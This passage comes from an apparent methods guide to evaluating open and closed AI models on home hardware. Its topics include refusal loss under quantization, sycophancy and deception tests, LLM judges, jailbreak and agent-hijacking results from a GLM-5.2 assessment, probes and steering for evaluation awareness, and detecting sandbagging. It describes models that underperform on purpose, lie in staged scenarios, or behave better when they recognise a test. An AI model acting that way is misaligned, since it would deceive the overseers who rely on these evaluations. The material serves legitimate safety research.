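| Qwen 2.5 7B, Q2_K (2-bit) | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The changes in refusals are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 requests per file. A 60-point fall is far larger than chance would produce with that many requests, but the smaller falls also depend on the grader. When graded by Kadadekar's judge model, no Q3_K_S file changed its refusal rate by more than 8.2 points, so the 3-bit file in the table would not reach the 10-point threshold. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses appear with either grader.

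Kaya found that compression can also make a model refuse more. On 400 adversarial requests, the 16-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit version with 34.8%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 6.2 to 14.0 points. The compressed model's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a separate setting designed to weaken refusals, a 4-bit Qwen model complied 6.2 points more often than the original, based on a judge's labels. A third model showed no significant change in either setting.

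Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights would cause the same shift by building fake versions of the rounding error. For each affected model, six versions had random errors of the same size as the real ones, and their average effect was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Another version reversed the sign of every real error. This also reversed the direction of the estimated effect, although the reversed result was not significant by itself for either model. The shift therefore depends mostly on the direction in which a particular file's weights are rounded, so findings from one 4-bit file cannot be assumed to hold for another.

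Perplexity is unlikely to show that rounding error has changed how often a model complies. With half the real rounding error, Llama predicted reference text almost as well as before, but its compliance rate fell by 5.8 points.

Q4_K_M, a 4-bit llama.cpp format popular for home use, did well in both studies. It never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points in Kadadekar's tests, and it caused no significant shift in the two models where Kaya tried it, though the intervals there still allow changes of about 4 to 6 points. Kaya also counts *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among the audits that found little change at 4 bits or more refusals in some models. These results are reassuring for small models in that format, but they are hardly any evidence about a 2-bit GLM-5.2 with more than half its experts missing.

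Compressing the key-value cache, which many people do to fit a longer context, carries a similar risk. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, and no bit width was safe for every model. English-only tests can miss part of the damage. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested English, Korean and Arabic, and found larger safety losses outside English.

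The remedy is the paired comparison used for capability scores. In Kaya's test of Llama, about 17% of the 400 labels changed between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. At that rate, a researcher can reliably detect a shift of about 6 points with 400 requests. The researcher also needs a control, because in another of Kaya's tests, using 8-bit versions changed 3% to 10% of individual labels without significantly changing any model's overall rate.

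### Sycophancy, deception and reactions to being tested

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. To measure it, a researcher asks a factual question neutrally, then asks it again in a fresh conversation where the user mentions believing a particular wrong answer. The score is the share of initially correct answers that change to the user's wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, then switches to the user's answer on 40 of those 160. The raw score is 25%, but some answers would change even if the user gave no opinion. If ten of the 160 change to the same wrong answer when the neutral question is repeated, the user's opinion accounts for about 19 percentage points.

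Tests of deception put the model in a scenario where it has a reason to lie. For example, the model might play a sales assistant whose instructions reward sales and whose notes mention a fault in the product. A customer then asks whether the product has any faults. A false answer alone doesn't show that the model lied, because it may have overlooked or misunderstood the note. A control conversation with the same notes but no reward shows whether the model can report the fault, and only items it answers truthfully there count towards the deception rate. Even then, the researcher has measured what the model writes while playing a part, and the model may behave differently in a real job.

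A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this through behaviour, a researcher can write each scenario twice, once with the usual signs of a test (a neat moral dilemma, a company with an invented name, an obvious trap) and once in the untidy style of real work. If the model lies in 5% of the first set and 15% of the second, recognition could explain the gap, but so could any other difference between the versions, such as length or how easily the model finds the relevant fact. Readers who don't know which version is which can help rule out some of these alternatives by judging whether each one looks like a test and whether both require the same thing of the model.

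With open-weight models, the researcher can read the full reasoning text, count how often it mentions a test, and compare behaviour with and without such remarks. Any difference shows only a correlation, since the scenarios that prompt the remarks may also be the ones that give the model the least incentive to lie. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is one reason researchers look at internal activations.

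All of these designs work on one home machine with a few hundred scenarios. The tests that Kadadekar and Kaya ran on compressed models did not include sycophancy or staged deception, so a 4-bit version could match the original in refusals but differ in sycophancy or deception.

### Grading by another model

Counting keywords such as "I can't help" is a poor way to tell whether a reply contains help, so most researchers have a second model, called a judge, read each request and reply and choose a label from a written rubric. For a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's keyword count and judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

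Two graders can agree often just because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each call 90% of replies refusals, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. This is why published agreement rates near 90% can mean different things:

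| Study | Graders | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| Kadadekar | Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.9% | 0.87 |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 14B and one human | 78% to 90% | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Only the last row involves a person, and its result is the least favourable. In Kaya's hardest setting, the judge labelled 21.1% of one Qwen model's replies harmful, while Kaya, grading by hand, labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge usually counted one only if it contained the harmful content. Because Kaya was also the study's sole author, even this comparison lacks an independent standard. Letting the model write longer replies would remove some of the ambiguity, but the test would take longer to run.

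Judges can also label identical replies differently. For 154 of the requests in Larsen's study, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature zero, but the Claude judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

Kadadekar cites earlier research that catalogued judges' biases towards their own outputs, longer answers and answers in a particular position. Self-preference matters most when the judge comes from the same family as one of two competing models, because it can then decide the ranking. It matters less when comparing two compressed versions of one model, because their writing styles are usually similar. To address this problem, Larsen regraded everything with a judge from another company. A home researcher can grade everything with two downloaded judges from different families and hand-label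 the replies on which they disagree.

Kaya used a similar shortcut to reduce the amount of reading. The human labels covered every pair in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, plus a random sample of the pairs in which it had given both the same label, for 800 replies in all. Kaya then weighted the sample to represent all the same-label pairs, which gave an estimate for the whole test.

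A local judge takes little time to run if it answers with one word. A 12-billion-parameter judge at 4 bits takes about 6 GB, and it can load after the tested model has finished. Grading 17,520 replies at 700 tokens each, including the request and rubric, means reading about 12 million tokens, which takes less than two hours at an assumed prefill speed of 2,000 tokens a second. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, generating the 17.5 million tokens would take over three days at 64 tokens a second. A judge that answers in one word, combined with a few hundred hand-checked labels, is usually a better use of the time.

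### No failures in 300 trials

The most serious failures may be rare, and a short test can easily miss them. Suppose a model goes through 300 independent trials and never once does the thing the researcher fears. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate *p* at which 300 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

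The upper bound is about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided Wilson interval used for benchmark scores would extend to about 1.3%.)

A failure rate below 1% can still be far too high. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. At 500 tokens per reply and 64 tokens a second, 30,000 trials would take a DGX Spark about 65 hours. That is feasible for short questions but impractical for agent tasks that take an hour each.

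Two common mistakes make the bound too low. The first is counting repeated runs of a scenario as independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the formula for shared sources gives about 55 effective trials and a bound of more than 5%. The second is assuming that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, 300 trials without a flagged failure give a bound of about 2%.

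The bound also applies only to the kind of situation tested. If all 300 scenarios are polite English conversations, it does not apply to what the model does as an agent with access to somebody's email.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates what an institution adds. CAISI, an American government centre, downloaded the weights and ran the 8-bit version on rented data-centre GPUs with Z.ai's recommended settings. It avoided Z.ai's own service and other hosts because their results might differ, especially on safeguards. As a check, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, including GPQA Diamond, where it measured 91.4 against Z.ai's 91.2.

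GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how harmful a request looked. CAISI wrote 30 private requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to develop working exploits for known software flaws. It also refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models and gave more detailed answers.

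For the cyber requests, CAISI repeated the test with 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) and kept the most effective for each model. With GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often made the replies less detailed. Measuring only compliance would miss this, so CAISI also counted the request-relevant keywords in each reply. Its biology test likewise measures compliance and detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

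CAISI also tested hijacking, where instructions hidden in an email, calendar entry or document are meant to turn an agent against its user. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept searching for new attacks was more successful, although GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed models. A home test that uses only published attacks will therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

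A home researcher can run tests with this many items, but 30 requests is a very small sample. By the calculation above, a model that refused all 30 could still comply with up to 9.5% of similar requests. Likewise, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks, but its refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as 26%.

Other parts are much harder to reproduce. The 8-bit weights do not fit on any single home machine, and a 2-bit version might refuse differently for the reasons Kaya and Kadadekar found. For the capability comparison, CAISI used versions of three closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which outsiders can rarely access. It then ran the safeguard tests with the public settings. Without this separation, a closed model's refusals could be mistaken for a lack of capability.

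For open-weight models, a refusal rate measures only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. People who host the weights themselves can remove the refusals, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. Dangerous-capability tests matter more for these models. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on a browser component, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38.1% and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

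Organisations outside the American government also run such tests. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy of the model on three suites, ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets. Japan's AI Safety Institute assessed the next model, GLM-5.3, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

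### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

Models outperform experts on some written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

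Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three of the tasks that formed the main outcome, as did five people without models (6.6%). The team had chosen the models for their strong scores on the relevant written tests, and the models' safety classifiers were off, so neither weak test scores nor blocked answers can easily explain the similar completion rates.

The models may still have helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% without models. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through a task, even if they did not finish it.

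A written test leaves out much of what decided these outcomes. Experts write its questions, using the right terms and supplying the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the steps by hand. The models often gave incorrect sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

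An uplift study measures a particular combination of person, model and task, and changing any of them may change the result. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show how much the models of late 2026 help, and more experienced users might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

A home computer doesn't make such a study much easier to run. This one needed an ethics board's approval, a biosafety laboratory, blinded assessors, an advisory board to review the risks of publication, and about 23,000 hours of participants' time. It was still too small, because the team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4% and observed much lower ones. At the observed rates, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%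 would take about 320 people in each group, by the sample-size formula used for benchmarks.

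## Experiments that need access to the weights

An API customer sees a model's text and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also see, and change, every number the model computes on the way to that text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box access" for sending inputs and reading outputs, and "white-box access" for full use of the weights. With white-box access, a researcher can:

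- read the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text
- change those activations during a run and observe the effect on the output
- fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples
- rerun the same version for years, whatever the developer does to its service

Most of this work uses the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its results to these numbers. In Qwen3.5-27B the list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 64 layers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of research tools from the Qwen team.

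### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations, as *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) explains. Many recent studies use probes to find out whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set out a recipe that later work has largely followed:

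1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the property. In one pair, the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is undergoing an evaluation.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activations at every layer.
3. At each layer, average the activations for the "test" texts and for the "ordinary use" texts, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe's direction.
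4. Run the model on new prompts with known labels and multiply their activations by the direction, which gives each prompt a score.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompt.

If each activation had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary use. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new prompt with activation (2.5, 4) then scores 2.5.

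The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means perfect separation.

A high AUROC can mislead in several ways. Researchers often report the score from the best layer, and the best of 64 layers will look better than chance even if the direction is meaningless. Nguyen's team therefore compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or special tokens. Researchers should also pick the best layer for each random direction, from the same set of layers used for the real one.

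The two kinds of prompt may also differ in format. In a popular set of 400 prompts, the "test" half consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary" half of real user requests, so a probe can separate them without detecting anything about evaluation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concludes from experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that probe accuracy may reflect prompt layout. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a better design, with 16 pairs of prompts that are matched in style, length and topic and kept separate from the four datasets used for scoring.

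Even with matched texts, a probe's results depend heavily on wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. On four Qwen2.5 models, one combination gave a correlation of +0.94 between probe score and model size, and another gave −0.82. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a design with one wording scores 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

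Noël ran the ten main models, which have up to 7 billion parameters, on a single GPU with 17 GB of memory, so a home researcher can do this work. Researchers should build each probe from many wordings and publish their code. Details that papers usually leave out, such as which tokens to average over, accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in Noël's scores.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), a probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished test prompts from others with an AUROC of 0.873. When asked directly whether the same prompts were tests, the model gave a usable answer 60% of the time, and 51% of those answers were correct.

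### Steering a model

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, a researcher can add it to the activations while the model writes. This is activation steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The number α sets the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For one experiment they proceeded roughly as follows:

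1. They built a direction from contrasting positive and negative texts, using the averaging method described above.
2. They fixed one layer in advance, near the middle of the model.
3. They generated text at a range of doses, including zero, and a separate classifier rated its sentiment.
4. They gave the model 200 GSM8K problems at several of those doses, to see whether steering had damaged its arithmetic.
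5. They repeated everything five times with fresh texts and questions.

Adding a vector of the same length can be a very different dose in different models. At the chosen layers, the activations had an average length of 9.4 in the Llama model and 403 in Gemma. A vector of length 10 would therefore be longer than Llama's average activation but only about 2.5% as long as Gemma's.

The check for damage has to be sensitive to the dose. The MMLU score, taken from one pass over the question, stayed flat at every dose because the model received the push only once, at the last token. When Bhandari and Wade pushed at every token, the score fell from 80% to 36%.

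A model's breakdown can also look like successful steering. Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning, but shortened it by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly stopped working. They excluded any dose at which more than 10% of outputs failed, because an empty answer would otherwise count as the shortest. A home experiment should also test random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction changes the text.

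### Memory for a 27-billion-parameter model

Probing and steering need little more memory than running the model. Ordinary fine-tuning needs far more, because the standard training method, Adam, keeps several numbers for every weight. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient (how the error changes with that weight), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients.

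Adapters avoid most of this memory use. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A 5,120 × 5,120 matrix has 26.2 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840, or 0.6% as many. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits during training.

| Job | Calculation | Memory or storage |
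|---|---|---|
| Load at 16 bits | 27 billion × 2 bytes | 54 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 27 billion × 16 bytes | 432 GB |
| Adapters with 100 million weights, 4-bit base | 13.5 to 17 GB + 100 million × 16 bytes | 15 to 19 GB |
| One layer's activations, a million tokens | 1 million × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 10 GB |
| All 64 layers, a million tokens | 64 × 10.24 GB | 655 GB |
| One vector per layer for 400 prompts | 400 × 64 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 0.26 GB |

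Both training figures leave out the intermediate results that the software stores to compute gradients, and these take more memory as the text gets longer. Adapter training should still fit on a 32 GB gaming card if the texts are moderately short. Full fine-tuning fits in a 512 GB Mac Studio in theory, but renting a server for a few hours would usually be more sensible.

A probe requires little storage because it uses only one averaged activation vector per prompt and layer. The data for a whole experiment fit on a memory stick, whereas saving activations for every token at every layer requires a large drive.

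### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a probe to find a property they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a list of candidate properties. It learns to rebuild each token's activation vector from a few features, which are directions drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

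*Qwen-Scope* contains SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. Those for Qwen3.5-27B have about 82,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. In one demonstration, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and when they suppressed it, the reply stayed in English. This selected example shows that such a repair is possible, but not how often it works.

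One SAE of that size has about 840 million weights (2 × 5,120 × 81,920) and takes 1.7 GB at 16 bits. A 128 GB machine can hold the full-precision model and SAEs for many of its layers. Most of the collection comes from base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. The 27-billion-parameter model is the exception, so it is the most useful for studying an assistant's behaviour.

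Training an SAE takes much more data than using one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some SAEs on 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma-2-2B and used up to 500 million elsewhere. At that model's width of 2,304, storing the activations would take 230 GB for 50 million tokens and 2.3 TB for 500 million. A patient home researcher could manage the smaller job, but for a 27-billion-parameter model it is much easier to download a published suite. Google's Gemma Scope is one such suite.

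### Compressed models and models on a drive

Most home researchers would run these experiments on compressed weights, and the evidence is encouraging down to 4 bits. Bhandari and Wade built the same steering directions at 16, 8 and 4 bits and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. Similarity to the 16-bit direction was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. Controlling sentiment reduced arithmetic ability about as much at 8 bits as at 16, but the 4-bit result was too uncertain to show whether the same was true there.

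*One Vector or Many?* (2026) also found that steering still worked at both levels of compression. Average activations moved by 2% to 3% at 8 bits and 7% to 11% at 4 bits. Compression can still change the behaviour under study. Before steering, 4-bit weights raised the average toxicity of one model's text by 12%, and in Bhandari and Wade's experiment they cut Mistral 7B's GSM8K score from 54.5% to 36.5%. The unsteered comparison therefore has to use the same compressed file as the steered run.

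Both studies used standard research formats, so their results may not hold for a 2-bit llama.cpp file, or for an SAE trained on full-precision activations and applied to compressed ones. A researcher can check the SAE by measuring how well it reconstructs the compressed model's activations.

Published tests of these methods do not seem to cover models whose experts stream from a drive. The methods should work in principle, because the engine computes activations the same way wherever the weights are stored, but someone would have to add code to save or change those activations. On the desktop that ran GLM-5.2 from a drive, one pass over all the experts takes about two minutes, so recording activations for 400 prompts would take roughly 14 hours. Generating 100 steered answers of 200 tokens at each of five doses would take nearly three days at 0.42 tokens a second.

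### Adding noise to find hidden ability

A model that sandbags deliberately does worse on a test than it could, so its score understates its ability, and its answers alone may not reveal this. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding random noise to the weights. The noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a model that is, it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability, which would raise the score.

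The team tried 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and calculated:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

Models told to answer honestly had ratios of 1.00 to 1.14, and the same models had ratios of 1.18 to 10.3 when told to underperform. Two models trained to hide their ability unless the prompt contained a password had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

Some of these cases would have looked suspicious even without the noise test. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the score without noise was below 10%, and guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. A more realistic test used Mistral Large, a model of about 120 billion parameters, which read a note implying that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, and all of them in two of the runs with noise. But removing a phrase about monitoring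 from the prompt was enough to make the model perform fully without noise.

The ratio uses the highest of about 500 scores, so luck alone can lift it above 1. Later evidence suggests that the signal is too weak to use without an honest model for comparison, contrary to what Tice and colleagues argue. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK's AISI and its partners tested several detection methods. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on certain tests, and a blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers tried adding noise after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. That difference was statistically significant but far too small to judge a single model by.

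In the game itself, the blue team correctly classified one of the five models using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. The probes flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms on honest models that the red team had trained to write oddly, for example with double negatives.

Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the blue team still classified only two of five correctly. These errors matter less to a home researcher who wants to know what a model can do, because the score after training is the more useful number whether or not the model was hiding anything. But the models in the game had learned a simple password rule, and Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove.

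Most of Tice and colleagues' experiments needed only one A100, a data-centre GPU, and the whole project cost about $2,600. Testing 100 questions at 100 noise levels, with five sets of noise at each level, requires 50,000 answers. On home hardware, this takes about two hours with one-letter answers and 300-token prompts, assuming a prefill speed of 2,000 tokens a second. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer at 64 tokens a second, it takes three months. A home researcher testing a reasoning model would do better to start with adapter training on one demonstration.

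### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, look for the cause inside the model, and fine-tune it to reveal abilities that prompts do not bring out.

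*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replies that black-box access is the necessary minimum, and that it also shows how the system behaves in practice, works with any kind of model and carries fewer risks for the developer. On this view, the useful question is when an audit needs more than black-box access.

The sandbagging game supports part of each position. Reading outputs failed against models trained to deceive the auditors, which supports Casper and colleagues. But the auditors' tools for looking inside the models were also unreliable, and only fine-tuning helped reliably. The case for fine-tuning access is therefore stronger than the case for access to activations, at least with the methods of 2025.

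Having the weights also doesn't give a researcher full access. Casper and colleagues add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A downloaded model rarely comes with all of these, so a home researcher may find a fault but be unable to trace its cause.

### Do findings on small models hold for large ones?

The main objection to home research of this kind is that it studies the wrong models, and some results support this objection. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models, 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion and over 90% on reasoning versions. Someone who tested only the smallest models would have concluded that the method does not work.

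The best layer to examine can also change with model size, so a layer chosen on a small model may be a poor choice for a large one. In Manek's study of 11 models, the best layer for detecting a test was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 3% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one.

Tice and colleagues' noise signal for models told to underperform did not weaken with size. On MMLU the ratio was 1.45 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.56 for a compressed 70-billion-parameter one, though the larger model had only one measurement per test. The signal was much weaker in the sandbagging game, which also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so size cannot explain the difference. The red team had trained one of its models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so how a model hides its ability probably matters more than its size.

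Claims about trends are the least reliable. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that probe scores for test recognition rise steadily from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, citing possible contamination. Manek included Qwen, found no sign that it had memorised the test set, and saw no steady rise. In the Gemma family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Noël then obtained both upward and downward trends from the same models by changing the wording.

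Ready-made probes may also fail on a new task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) evaluated ten probes meant to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and several existing directions scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The objection is therefore strong against extrapolating a number or a trend and weaker against using small models to develop a method. It also loses force as home machines grow. The table gives the memory for the largest model in each study, weights alone:

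| Study | Largest model | Memory at 16 bits | Home machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noël, main ten models | 7 billion | 15 GB | 24 GB graphics card |
| Bhandari and Wade | 9 billion | 18 GB | 24 GB graphics card |
| Boxo and colleagues | 14 billion | 28 GB | 32 GB graphics card, barely |
| Manek | 32 billion | 64 GB | 128 GB shared-memory box |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 70 billion | 140 GB | 512 GB workstation, or a 128 GB box at 8 bits |
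| Taylor and colleagues | 70 billion | 140 GB | the same |
| Tice and colleagues | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 512 GB workstation |

Manek, an independent researcher, rented data-centre GPUs with a grant, and Chaudhary's team used NVIDIA H200s for about 30 hours. Owners of a DGX Spark could now repeat most of this work, though more slowly. They could also test a finding on the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, which all have published SAEs. An effect that appears at all three sizes is more likely to hold in a larger model, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Outsiders usually cannot check whether the effect holds in a closed model.

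### Remote access to larger models

For models that do not fit on home hardware, a researcher can rent a server or use a shared service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The researcher writes code that reads or changes a model's activations, using NNsight, an extension of the programming library PyTorch. NDIF runs that code on shared GPUs that already hold the model, so many users can share one loaded copy.

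The user's home internet connection can become the bottleneck. One layer's activations for a million tokens, from a model with a width of 5,120, are a 10 GB download, so it makes sense to calculate averages or probe scores on the server and download only those. Operators can change or withdraw the models they host, so a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment years later should keep a copy of the weights, even if no machine at home can run them.

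Casper and colleagues suggest similar remote access, which they call "de facto white-box access", for audits of closed models. Auditors could run any analysis they liked on the weights, including probes, steering and fine-tuning, without being able to copy them. Unlike a service for open-weight models, this needs the developer's agreement.

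## Independent evaluators: testing over an API and earning credibility

Testing a closed model over an API takes only a laptop and money for tokens, but the researcher has much less control over how the provider processes each prompt.

### A bill for 500 questions

The researcher opens an account with the provider and puts an access key into the harness. The harness sends each question with the model's name and settings such as reasoning effort. The provider returns an answer and a token count, and charges separately for input and output. Reasoning tokens normally count as output, even if the researcher never sees them.

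cost = questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Asking 500 questions four times each produces 2,000 answers. If a question takes 300 tokens and an answer 10,000, most of them reasoning, the total is 0.6 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. In April 2026 Hugging Face listed two prices far apart, which give these bills:

| Price level | Per million tokens, input / output | 10,000 tokens per answer | 500 tokens per answer |
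|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | $1,509 | $84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 / $0.40 | $8.06 | $0.46 |

Both models are old, so the table is only a guide to the range. For a rough check, we can use the costs of newer models in *Agentic WeirdML*, part of a benchmark described below. A run of five calls cost about $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $2.60 with GPT-5.5. If a hard question costs as much as one of those calls, 2,000 answers would cost about $720 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1,040 with GPT-5.5.

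Output length is the hardest part of the cost to predict. Potash (2026) found in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* that Gemini 3.8 Flash could use 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens in a single call at its highest setting. At 45,000 tokens per answer, the bills for long answers would be about 4.5 times as large. A 20-question trial and a spending limit on the account prevent most unexpected charges. Wrong answers also cost money, and failed runs used 62% of a $125,606 budget in *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics.

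### What an API customer cannot see or control

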